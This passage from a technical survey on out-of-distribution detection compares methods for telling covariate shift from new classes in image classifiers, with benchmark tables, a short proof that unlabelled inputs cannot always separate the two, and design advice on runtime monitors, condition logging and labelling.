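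DART then splits the batch by these scores, drops outliers and averages the features in each group. Each prototype moves a fifth of the way towards its group's average. The method repeats this at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because noise and blur damage different layers. Every tenth batch, it compares the prototypes with a group of inputs with high softmax scores, and swaps the two prototypes if they appear to be reversed.

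The test stream had 100 batches, each with 100 images of known classes and 100 of new ones. Lee and colleagues applied the same corruption, at the highest severity, to every image, and repeated the test for 15 corruptions and five collections of new classes. The table gives average AUROC with ImageNet as the known classes.

| Detector | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 86.94% | 72.81% |
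| ODIN | 81.86% | 80.01% |
| KNN | 75.87% | 37.77% |
| ViM | 87.60% | 30.28% |
| OODD | 86.93% | 73.71% |
| DART | 96.13% | 89.05% |

KNN and ViM compare inputs with the training data and fall far below chance on corrupted images. DART uses no training data during deployment, but with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, its AUROC on corrupted images was 77.69%, compared with 83.56% for OODD, another detector that updates itself during use.

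DART's average on ImageNet obscures a weak result on ImageNet-O, the collection whose new classes are most like the known ones. Its AUROC on corrupted images was 66.63% there, less than one percentage point above OODD, compared with between 93% and 99% on four collections of scenes, textures and wild species. Of the five collections, ImageNet-O is the closest to the example Lee and colleagues use to justify their method, a car that encounters an unfamiliar vehicle but never a satellite image.

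Several other results depend on how the researchers composed the stream:

| Change to the stream | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of known and new classes | 96.46% |
| 90% known classes | 70.31% |
| 90% known, after five balanced batches and with slower updates | 96.21% |
| 99% known, after five balanced batches and with slower updates | 89.20% |
| Five collections of new classes mixed together | 68.08% |
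| Known classes severely corrupted, new classes mildly | 0.29% |

The balanced start solves much of the problem with rare new classes, but an operator without labels can't easily arrange for half of the first thousand images to come from new classes. Otsu's method also divides every batch in two, even a batch with no new classes.

The last row shows DART failing. Its AUROC of 0.29% means it separated the two groups almost perfectly but mistook each for the other. Lee and colleagues suspect that the check for swapped prototypes failed because the severely corrupted known images had lower softmax scores than the mildly corrupted new ones. They consider such a stream unlikely where both groups share the same surroundings. But even there, fog could obscure a distant known sign severely and a new one close to the camera only mildly.

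### Detectors that take class names as text

Vision-language models such as CLIP seem to offer a way around these problems. An operator can write down the known classes, and the model compares each image with their names. Adding a class takes a word instead of a new training set. The simplest detector, MCM, turns the similarities into probabilities and flags an image if none is high. Others also compare the image with words unrelated to the known classes:

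S(x) = Σ_known exp(s/τ) / (Σ_known exp(s/τ) + Σ_other exp(s/τ))

Here s is the similarity between the image and a word, and τ controls how sharply the score responds to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.01, "dog" is the only known class, and "gasket" is the only other word. A photograph with a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.28 to "gasket" has a score of 88%. If fog lowers the similarities to 0.27 and 0.26, the score falls to 73%, although "dog" is still the better match.

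Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) point out in *ClusterMine* that the list of known names may be incomplete or become less suitable after deployment. Their method infers the names by grouping the training images by appearance, matching each image to the best of about 79,000 English nouns and adjectives, and giving each group the word that most of its images match. It treats all the remaining words as unrelated.

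The method was tested with a large CLIP model, using covariate-shifted versions of ImageNet in place of the ordinary photographs. The table compares the method with NegLabel, which starts from the correct class names. The AUROC values are averages over six collections of new classes.

| Images of known classes | ClusterMine | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 94.56% | 92.27% |
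| Newly collected photographs (ImageNetV2) | 92.70% | 90.49% |
| Sketches | 92.47% | 93.06% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 90.78% | 91.70% |
| Noise, blur and other corruptions (ImageNet-C) | 88.94% | 86.33% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 86.76% | 84.43% |

These detectors perform far better on drawings than the image-only detectors that scored below 50% with ImageNet-R as the known classes, though the tests used different new classes. CLIP was trained on captioned web images, which include many drawings, so a sketch of a dog may differ little from its training data. Corruption still lowers ClusterMine's score by more than 5 points and almost doubles its FPR@95, from 25.26% to 49.21%.

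Adaloglou and colleagues left the new-class images unchanged, so their test does not cover images with both shifts. Lee and colleagues corrupted both known-class and new-class images, using a smaller CLIP model and different collections of new classes. MCM's AUROC fell from 96.39% to 81.43%, and three more complex vision-language detectors lost 11 to 19 points. DART, applied to the same CLIP features, fell only from 99.65% to 96.30%, but it was tested on balanced batches, which suit it.

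Class names also don't make similar classes easy to separate. With a smaller CLIP model and no added covariate shift, ClusterMine's AUROC was only 76.33% on SSB-hard, whose new classes resemble the known ones.

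## What inputs alone can say about the kind of shift

Every method for mixed data assumes something about how inputs from new classes differ from covariate-shifted inputs from familiar classes. SCONE, for example, needs the new classes to lie further from the training data. Some such assumption is unavoidable when the only evidence is unlabelled inputs, as a short derivation shows.

### Two worlds with identical images

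Suppose a sign classifier receives a batch of blurred images. In one possible world they are known signs under snow, which is covariate shift. In another they are a new type of sign that looks the same, which is semantic shift. The images have the same distribution in both worlds:

P_snow(X) = P_new(X)

Let g be any procedure that takes the batch and either accepts or rejects it. Its input has the same distribution in both worlds, so its output does too:

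P_snow(g rejects) = P_new(g rejects) = r

This argument applies to any g that takes only the inputs, so a larger network or a better score doesn't help. A larger batch doesn't help either, because even infinitely many unlabelled images only determine P(X), and the two worlds differ in P(Y|X).

The right actions are nevertheless opposite. Suppose that accepting a new sign costs 10, needlessly rejecting a known one costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost is r under snow and 10(1 − r) with the new sign, and no value of r makes both zero. If q is the probability that the sign is new, rejecting costs 1 − q on average and accepting costs 10q. It is therefore better to reject when

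10q > 1 − q, or q > 1/11

which is about 9%. The threshold depends on the costs. On a fast road, where stopping is dangerous, a needless rejection might cost 5, and the threshold would rise to one third. The images determine neither the costs nor q.

A shift can also leave the distribution of inputs unchanged. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2020) gives the example of health centres that grade the same scans on slightly different scales. P(Y|X) differs between the centres even if P(X) is identical, and correcting the difference may require relabelling some of the scans. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* likewise warns against treating similar distributions of predictors and outcomes as proof that no shift has occurred.

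### Evidence from the surrounding conditions

An operator can estimate q from other sources, such as weather reports, notices from road authorities or past records of how often new signs appear in each kind of place. Suppose that 2% of inputs are new in familiar conditions and 15% in unfamiliar ones. Evidence from the image then changes these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

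odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the input belongs to a new class than if it belongs to a known one. With a ratio of 5, the odds of a new class rise from 2:98 to 10:98 in familiar conditions, a probability of about 9%. In unfamiliar conditions they rise from 15:85 to 75:85, or about 47%.

The last column of the table is for a detector that cannot tell which conditions it is in. That column assumes that a tenth of inputs come from unfamiliar conditions, so 3.3% of all inputs are new.

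| Likelihood ratio | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions | Conditions unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 2% | 15% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 41% | 12% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 47% | 15% |

With a threshold of 1/11, the detector in the last column wrongly accepts inputs from unfamiliar conditions when the image gives no evidence. Rejecting them would give a lower expected loss, since 15% of them are new. The detector also wrongly rejects inputs from familiar conditions when the ratio is 4.

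Some methods deliberately make a detector less sensitive to changes in style or setting. For instance, a detector that uses only the semantic half of the CLIP features discards most of the information about style. Gabetni and colleagues point out that domain adaptation and domain generalisation may also remove the information that reveals a change of setting. Removing it makes sense if the setting is unrelated to the class, but if new classes tend to appear under new conditions, it discards evidence that could help detect them.

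The table assumes that the same evidence is equally informative in all conditions, but bad weather can make it less informative. In the earlier invented example of signs in fog, an alarm had a likelihood ratio of 12 in clear weather and 1.6 in fog. The alarm would raise the 2% to 20% in clear weather, but the 15% to only 22% in fog.

The rates of 2% and 15% also have to hold where the system is used. In the confounded X-ray datasets, the source of an image predicted COVID-19 perfectly during training but not elsewhere. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different causes of shift occur together more often than not. That would make unfamiliar conditions a useful warning, but the conjecture doesn't provide a rate.

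### Learning to detect classes that are absent from training

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study when a detector trained only on known classes can succeed. They call OOD detection learnable if, as the training set grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that any classifier of the chosen type could achieve. This has to hold for every distribution under consideration and every share π of new-class inputs. The error of a classifier h is

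R_π(h) = (1 − π) · R_known(h) + π · R_new(h)

where R_known and R_new are its errors on known and new classes. The researchers prove that learnability requires the following condition for every π:

lowest R_π = (1 − π) · lowest R_known + π · lowest R_new

In other words, a single classifier must be able to do as well as possible on both known and new classes. The identical signs violate this condition. A classifier that accepts everything can avoid all errors on the known signs, and one that rejects everything makes none on the new sign, so the right-hand side is zero. But any single classifier treats the identical known and new signs alike, so when π is one half, it is wrong at least half the time.

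More training data can't help because the algorithm is never trained on a new class, so it produces the same classifier whatever π is. That classifier's error is a straight line when plotted against π. When known and new classes overlap, the lowest achievable error is a bent line, so no single classifier can match it at every π.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap. The neural networks they study can learn to detect every non-overlapping new class only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee has little practical value.

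When a minimum distance separates new classes from known ones, a nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best possible error with enough data and under some technical conditions. Fang and colleagues suggest that this separation exists in benchmarks where both class and style change, such as handwritten digits against photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 may overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave open whether detection is learnable in such cases.

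The theory assumes that known classes look the same in use as in training, so it covers semantic shift without covariate shift. If new signs lie at least 5 units from known ones in clear weather, but snow can move a known sign by 6, then snow can close the gap and the guarantee no longer applies.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extend the theory to the usual evaluation metrics and again find that some of the conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the existing theory too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, in which one amount of data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, in which the amount can vary. Several negative results become positive under the weaker,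 non-uniform requirement, but it doesn't help with the identical signs, because no amount of data is enough there.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator who can't identify the shift might settle for knowing the model's current accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that this is no easier. Even if the operator knows the full training distribution and P_test(X) exactly, and there are no restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy in use is determined only if assumptions about the shift also determine P_test(Y|X).

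Their example uses two overlapping bell curves, but a simpler one with invented numbers makes the same point. Half the X-rays in a training set show pneumonia and half are healthy. The images look cloudy in 90% of the pneumonia cases and 30% of the healthy ones. A classifier that labels cloudy images as pneumonia and the rest as healthy is wrong 20% of the time. After deployment, the share of cloudy images rises from 60% to 78%.

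| Explanation | What it implies | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: P(Y\|X) is unchanged | 61% of patients have pneumonia | 22% |
| Label shift: P(X\|Y) is unchanged | 80% of patients have pneumonia | 14% |
| Semantic shift: a new disease always looks cloudy | 45% of patients have the new disease | 56% |

Garg and colleagues consider the first two explanations. Both fit the same images, so a method that estimates the error correctly under one gives the wrong answer under the other. Their analysis keeps the label set fixed, which leaves out the possibility of a new disease. That possibility widens the range of possible errors much further.

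Average Thresholded Confidence is a practical method for predicting a classifier's error on unlabeled images. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out images below it equals the classifier's error on those images. If the classifier mislabels 10% of them, 10% fall below the threshold. If 25% of the images seen in deployment fall below the same threshold, the method predicts an error of 25%. This works if the threshold separates right from wrong predictions as well after the shift as before.

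The estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But on one set of animal photographs, the average gap between predicted and true accuracy was 4.2 points for familiar subtypes of each class and 11.4 points for new ones. The new subtypes still belonged to known classes, so the test did not include semantic shift.

### Identifying shifts in medical images

These results don't rule out useful separation, because most images are less ambiguous than the blurred signs. Gabetni and colleagues give a formula for the lowest possible error when sorting two equally common groups:

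lowest error = ½ · (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the TV between snowy known signs and new signs is 0.8, the best possible detector misclassifies 10% of them. Achieving that error rate requires knowing what both groups look like, and each practical method makes an assumption instead.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes covariate shift from prevalence shift, in which a disease becomes more or less common. The method first compares a batch of new images with reference images, using both the diagnostic model's outputs and features from a separate network trained without labels. Both comparisons are necessary because comparing outputs was better at detecting changes in prevalence but often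 missed changes of scanner. On mammograms from different scanners, it detected only 25% of the shifts in batches of 250 examinations, while comparing features from trained networks detected at least 80%.

If the batch differs from the reference, the method estimates the new prevalence and resamples the reference images to match it. The method reports prevalence shift if this removes the difference in features. If a difference in features remains, it reports covariate shift, or both kinds of shift if the resampling removed a difference in the outputs.

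The method therefore assumes that covariate shift changes the inputs in a way that no change in prevalence could reproduce. This assumption is false in the invented X-ray example, where cloudiness is the only feature. Resampling the reference to 80% pneumonia makes exactly 78% of the images cloudy, so the method would report prevalence shift even if the true cause were covariate shift. Such a perfect match is less likely with real images because they have many more features.

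Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on changes in scanner, hospital, patient sex and prevalence, using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They didn't test it on new classes, and it has no category for them. If a new disease changed the features in a way that resampling couldn't reproduce, the method would classify the change as covariate shift, alone or mixed with prevalence shift.

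Even a correctly identified covariate shift may do no harm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, changed the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers in directions that the final layer ignores. If a final layer computes the difference between two features, for example, adding 5 to both leaves its output unchanged. A monitor of the features raised an alarm for all six such changes, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. When the researchers altered the images, such as by blurring or rotating them, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the output monitor in 52%.

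The change in average predicted probability, an output signal, best predicted how much the probabilities would worsen, but a feature-based signal best predicted losses in the classifiers' ability to rank patients. Badea and colleagues did not test new classes, and a new disease that the model confidently labelled as a known one could leave the outputs looking normal.

### Frequencies and diffusion models

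*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* uses a definition based on image frequency, which needs no labels because it assumes that coarse content carries the meaning and fine detail carries the covariates. Its detector blurs an image to get the coarse part, then subtracts that from the original to get the fine part. A normalising flow then estimates how probable the fine part is, given the coarse part.

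The final score combines this probability with how sharply the probability changes when the pixels change. The detector calculates how many standard deviations each value lies from its training average and adds the two results. It reached an average AUROC of 74.9% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 72.3% on corrupted images from a 200-class version of ImageNet.

Some of these corruptions, such as reduced contrast, have the same problem as thick fog and don't fit the paper's definition of covariate shift. The assumption also fails if a new sign differs from a known one only in a small symbol, since the difference is in the fine detail. The main tests include no new classes. The paper also reports success at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, but the class and the style change together in that test.

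Jaziri and colleagues use several measurements instead of one definition. They prove that a single score can fail to distinguish different shifts. Suppose foggy known signs and clear new signs all get a novelty score of 7. A stream with 80% foggy known signs and 20% clear new ones then produces the same scores as a stream with the proportions reversed. Unlike in the snow example, the images differ, so another measurement might separate them.

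The DISC method uses a diffusion model trained to remove noise from ordinary images. DISC adds different amounts of noise to an image, has the model remove it, and compares the results with the original using several measures of pixel error, structure, texture and perceived similarity. Together, these measurements describe the image's shift.

The researchers then trained a small network on labelled examples to identify the kind of shift from these measurements. With ImageNet as the training data, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 34% for a network that used the scores of all the standard detectors together. With CIFAR-10, the two networks were almost equal, at 71.3% and 70.8% respectively. The proof doesn't explain the gain on ImageNet, because it also applies to a set of scores if different images can share all of them.

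DISC was tested on new classes, including butterflies and handwritten digits, but each came from its own dataset, so the network may have recognised the dataset rather than detected that the class was new. DISC also requires the operator to have examples of every kind of shift in advance. Jaziri and colleagues did not combine new classes with corruptions, and a network trained this way would have to assign a new sign in snow to one of the kinds of shift it was trained on.

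### Detecting covariate shift without examples

Gabetni and colleagues tested how well existing methods detect covariate shift when they have no examples of shifted images. Fourteen of the methods were OOD detectors that use a trained classifier, and twelve were anomaly detectors that model what ordinary images look like. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC in each group, with ordinary ImageNet photographs as the ID data.

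| Shifted images of known classes | OOD detectors | Anomaly detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNetV2) | 54–59% | 50–55% |
| AI-generated images | 50–61% | 55–62% |
| Noise, blur and other corruptions | 50–80% | 60–86% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 64–87% | 50–64% |

Without examples of shifted images, a detector has to assume that they look unusual, but the newly collected photographs barely do. The researchers' method, S-PUNA, instead learns from an unlabelled pool that contains shifted images. It starts by treating a few dozen images far from the training data as shifted and a few dozen close to it as ordinary. It then repeatedly adds similar images to each group and trains a classifier to tell the groups apart.

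S-PUNA reached an AUROC of 96% on the newly collected photographs and 97% on the renditions when half the pool had shifted. But what it learns may not carry over to another shift. After training with corrupted images, it scored only 57% on AI-generated ones.

These tests included no new classes either. S-PUNA assumes that whatever stands out in the pool is covariate shift. If the pool also contained new types of signs, the method would probably group many of them with known signs in snow, because it looks for images far from the training data without using their labels.

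## What the cases share, where they differ and what follows for design

Operators may not be able to tell from an unlabelled input which shift has occurred, but they often have other information. In each case below, some record or extra data could have helped separate the shifts, though not always in time.

| Case | What changed | How the shifts became entangled | What could separate them | What people did |
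|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | Heavy rain, and water too deep to cross | One storm caused both | Logs of what each car detected and decided | Waymo restricted driving where floods were likely |
| Closed freeway lanes | Unusual arrangements of signs, cones and patrol cars | The kind of shift depends on how engineers wrote the labels | The list of labels, and the logs | Waymo updated the software, then left the freeways |
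| Unknown objects in bad weather | The objects and the weather | Weather changes the novelty scores of known and new things | Photographs of the same object and place in different weather | Researchers trained detectors on images with both shifts |
| Sepsis alerts | A new disease, sicker patients, perhaps more testing | One pandemic caused all of these | COVID-19 test results and the timing of laboratory orders | The University of Michigan paused the alerts |
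| COVID-19 X-rays | The disease and the source of the images | The new class arrived from new hospitals | Images with and without the disease from every hospital | Researchers tested the classifiers on other sources |
| Malware | Program code and family names | Analysts draw and redraw families after programs arrive | Expert reports, often more than a year late | Researchers built systems that pass doubtful programs to analysts |
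| ImageNet tests | Class and style | Novelty is a matter of degree, and new classes often come in a new style | Human labels for both class and style | Researchers removed ambiguous classes or graded each shift |

### Links in the world, the data and the definitions

The storms and the pandemic each caused covariate shift and semantic shift together. Better datasets and clearer definitions can't break the link between heavy rain and deep water. Engineers have to test systems under both shifts at once. They can also use a storm warning as evidence that a flood is more likely.

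In the COVID-19 X-rays, the link between hospital and disease was in the data, so collecting the missing combinations would remove it. The same remedy works for benchmarks that take all their new classes from collections with a different style.

Part of the difficulty in the malware and freeway cases comes from the definitions. Collecting more programs won't settle whether a descendant of Cerberus is a variant or a new family. Developers can write down the label set, with a date and rules for borderline cases, and score a detector under each plausible version of that set. Similar ambiguities arise in medicine. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists both different scanners and a new disease in a pandemic as causes of covariate shift. Under the label-set definition, the new disease is semantic shift for any classifier that should name it but has no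 label for it.

The sepsis alerts need two remedies. Recording COVID-19 test results would help separate the causes of the alerts, and a written definition of sepsis would settle which alerts were correct.

### What a detector should catch

Designers also have to decide which inputs a detector should reject. It can reject only inputs from new classes, as in full-spectrum detection, or any input that departs from the training data. It can also reject the inputs that the particular model in use will get wrong.

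| Input | Target: new classes | Target: any departure | Target: model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, labelled correctly | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary, labelled wrongly | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Covariate-shifted, labelled correctly | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Covariate-shifted, labelled wrongly | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| New class | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue for targeting model errors. They give each test input a value

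z = +1 if f(x) = y, and z = −1 otherwise

where f(x) is the classifier's label and y the correct one. The detector should accept inputs with z = +1 and reject the rest. A new-class image always gets −1, because the classifier cannot output its correct label. The other targets are special cases. Rejecting only new classes is right for a classifier that labels every image of a known class correctly. Rejecting every departure is right for one that labels all ordinary images correctly and all shifted ones wrongly.

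Averly and Chao tested five existing detectors on ImageNet classifiers with different architectures and training methods, using four collections of covariate-shifted images and eight of images from new classes. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of covariate-shifted images that the classifier labels correctly, and the second is the percentage that the softmax score accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images.

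| Shifted images | ResNet-50 | CLIP, ResNet-50 | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | CLIP, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 72.4 / 93.9 | 59.5 / 95.4 | 68.8 / 94.8 | 75.8 / 94.6 |
| Sketches | 24.1 / 65.7 | 35.5 / 78.4 | 48.2 / 83.7 | 59.6 / 87.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 / 71.6 | 60.6 / 92.3 | 77.6 / 94.1 | 87.7 / 96.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0 / 81.5 | 22.8 / 89.5 | 50.1 / 89.7 | 70.7 / 91.2 |

These results support neither accepting nor rejecting all shifted images. CLIP with ViT-L/14 labels 87.7% of ImageNet-R correctly, and rejecting the whole dataset would discard those images. ResNet-50 labels 63.8% of it wrongly, so accepting everything would let those errors through. Filtering by softmax score gives ResNet-50 only limited protection, because it accepts 71.6% of the images when at most 36.2% of the full set can have a correct label. At least about half of the accepted images are therefore labelled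 wrongly.

For the main tests, Averly and Chao set the threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary images that the classifier labels correctly. Detectors tend to score these images as more familiar than mislabelled ones, so this threshold is stricter than one based on all ordinary images. With ResNet-50, all five detectors accepted fewer new-class images under the stricter threshold, and the softmax score improved the most. The softmax score was the best at finding the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images and generally the best at finding them on covariate-shifted images. No detector was consistently the best at rejecting new-class images.

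Averly and Chao also found that the more accurate a classifier was on shifted images, the better the detectors identified its correct labels. Part of this is due to their use of the F1 score, which rises with the classifier's accuracy even if the detector accepts everything and so can't distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones. Such a detector has an F1 score of 2a/(1 + a), where a is the classifier's accuracy. On ImageNet-R, that is 53% for ResNet-50 and 93% for CLIP with ViT-L/14.

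It makes sense for a detector to target the classifier's errors even without covariate shift. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector of new classes, which rejects every new-class image and accepts every ordinary one. In at least half of 18 tests, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because classifiers also mislabel ordinary images. The share missed depends on how common new classes are. Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 ordinary images and, necessarily, every new-class image. The detector misses 50 of 1,050 errors if there are 1,000 new-class images, but 50 of 60 if there are only 10.

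Research on failure detection has the same aim. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) report that methods designed for OOD detection are poorly suited to failure detection. *TrustLoRA* (2025) reports that covariate shift makes failure detection harder because a model's confidence in its correct predictions then overlaps with its confidence in its wrong ones.

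### Objections to targeting errors

The detection target changes with every model, as Guérin and colleagues acknowledge. Replacing ResNet-50 with CLIP using ViT-L/14 changes the right decision for at least 51.5% of ImageNet-R images, because the models' accuracies differ by that much. Test results therefore no longer apply once engineers retrain a model, and published scores are harder to compare. Developers can repeat their tests with little extra work by keeping their labelled images and running the new model on them.

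A more serious problem is that a monitor for errors can miss a new class that causes none. Averly and Chao's tests rule this out by counting every new-class image as an error, but it can happen when people judge correctness more coarsely than by class. For example, a malware detector that labels a new malware family "malicious" is right, so the monitor should not raise an alarm. Analysts would still want to know about the family, because its later versions might escape the detector. Developers should therefore count new classes separately, even if they don't reject them.

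This target also does not remove the limits on what can be learned from unlabelled inputs, because a correctly labelled sign in snow can still look identical to a new kind of sign.

Some errors are also hard to detect from a classifier's features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Training didn't require the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was only 53.7%. Every dog image belongs to a new class and is misclassified, so changing the target from new classes to errors doesn't make the score any better at finding the dogs.

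A monitor can reject an input without identifying the kind of shift, but engineers need to know which kind it is to repair the model. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for a change in disease prevalence when the data has actually undergone covariate shift may make a model's probabilities much less reliable.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Designers can also combine monitors with different targets. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies three monitors to a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the approved range. The second flags images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or edges. The third compares the model's internal features with those from correct detections. The first three columns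 of figures are percentages of all 2,212 test images, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Model errors | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
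| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors catch about half the errors, but they reject 41% of all images, and the error rate falls only from 20.2% among all images to 17.7% among those they accept. The monitors for operating conditions and unusual images do little better than rejecting images at random. About 22% of the images they reject contain errors, compared with 20% of all images.

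The monitor for model errors did best on these images, but it failed under heavy artificial noise. With that noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. Dario and colleagues explain that this monitor depends on the same network that the noise disrupts. The monitor for unusual images rejected every noisy image. The researchers therefore recommend filtering out clearly unusual images first and using the error monitor on the rest, though their tests included no new classes.

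*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes that landing systems also check for the features the model normally relies on and reject a prediction if they are absent. This could catch confident errors on images that look normal.

### Test all four combinations

The street-scene experiments show why separate benchmarks for bad weather and new objects are not enough. A test should include known and new classes in both familiar and changed conditions, and use the same threshold throughout. The invented figures for traffic signs in fog illustrate what such a test can reveal.

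| Share flagged | Clear weather | Fog | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signs | 5% | 50% | +45 points |
| New signs | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Gap between new and known | 55 points | 30 points | −25 points |

The detector flags more new signs in fog, but the gap between new and known signs shrinks by 25 points. If this change, the interaction between the shifts, were zero, developers could predict the rate for new signs in fog by adding the separate effects. They should test the same types of sign in both kinds of weather and report the classifier's accuracy on known signs in each.

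A single average would hide the interaction. When Lee and colleagues mixed clean and noisy images of both known and new classes in the same batches, the softmax score's AUROC was 67.43%. If clean and noisy images were equally common in both groups, this figure is the average of four comparisons, such as noisy known images against clean new ones. Some of the four could be much worse than the average. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face images, partly addresses this by separately testing new-class detection within one visual domain and across several.

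### Record the conditions

The sepsis and X-ray cases show the value of storing the site, device and time with each input. For a car, the record should also include the weather. A table of hospitals and diagnoses would have shown which combinations were missing from the X-ray data before anyone trained a classifier. *Causality matters in medical imaging* uses the term "acquisition shift" for changes in the scanner, resolution, contrast or protocol, all of which a hospital can log. Developers can use these records to break down test results and alarms, but they should be careful about giving the records to the classifier, which might learn to predict a disease from the hospital's name.

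Developers can also use recorded conditions to estimate how much a safety check helps. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a system intended only for use in Germany. If half of all out-of-scope uses are abroad and a location check detects 99% of those, it catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. Developers can't calculate a comparable figure for a learned detector, because they have no representative sample of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive.

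### Label some of the flagged inputs

Labelling a few inputs can resolve questions that unlabelled inputs cannot, however many there are. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2024) used the same mixture of images as the main SCONE experiment, but with textures as the new class. People labelled a small number of images, and the paper used these labels to train both the classifier and a separate detector.

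The method chooses images by their gradients, which describe how the network would change if it trained on each image with its predicted label. It subtracts the average gradient of the ordinary training images from each image's gradient, then measures how far the result extends along the direction in which the stream's gradients vary most. A large value suggests that the image has shifted.

| Labels | Images chosen | New-class images accepted | Accuracy on noisy images |
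|---|---|---|---|
| None (SCONE) | None | 37.15% | 85.56% |
| 100 | Near the edge of the ordinary range | 41.72% | 85.12% |
| 100 | Highest scores | 22.16% | 86.62% |
| 1,000 | Random | 9.45% | 89.22% |
| 1,000 | Highest scores | 4.91% | 90.31% |
| 2,000 | Highest scores | 3.60% | 91.09% |

The choice of which images to label matters most when people can label only a few. Of the 100 images with the highest scores, 57 were noisy and 43 belonged to the new class. Of 100 images near the edge of the ordinary range, only 6 belonged to the new class, which gave the detector little to learn from. The tests used the same new class that people had labelled, so they don't show how well the detector would handle a different new class.

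Labels also help to explain a rise in alarms. The operator of the hypothetical sign classifier could label a random sample of 50 of its 203 alarms. She would find about 17 new signs, enough to rule out fog as the only cause.

However, labelling only flagged inputs would give her an unrepresentative sample of the stream. In the experiment, new classes made up 43% of the highest-scoring images but only 10% of the stream. She would also miss any new signs the detector had accepted. Part of the budget should therefore go to inputs chosen at random from the whole stream. In malware analysis, some of these labels will be provisional.

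### Limit the operating conditions

If the cause is still unclear, the operator can restrict where or when the system runs, as Waymo did on roads likely to flood. Michigan took this to the extreme by pausing its sepsis alerts. Dario and colleagues note that most checks on operating conditions are simple rules, which engineers can verify and certify.

Restrictions also take away useful service, so the operator should decide in advance what evidence would justify lifting them. For closed freeway lanes, this could be results from familiar and unfamiliar lane layouts, each by day and at night.

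### Where the two kinds are enough

The distinction between covariate shift and semantic shift works well when a hospital replaces a scanner and nothing else changes. The hospital knows the date of the change, the possible diagnoses stay the same, and doctors can confirm that the new images support the same judgements. This is covariate shift, and the hospital can adapt the model using images from the new scanner. The distinction also works well for semantic shift when a road authority announces a new sign while the cameras and conditions stay the same. Engineers can then collect pictures of the sign and add a class.

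In both examples, separating the two kinds of shift depends on records and human judgement as well as the inputs, and on nothing else changing at the same time. If the new scanner arrives with a new clinic, the patients may be different too. A sharper scanner might also reveal abnormalities that the old one missed, and doctors might want new labels for them.

### Systems that write free text

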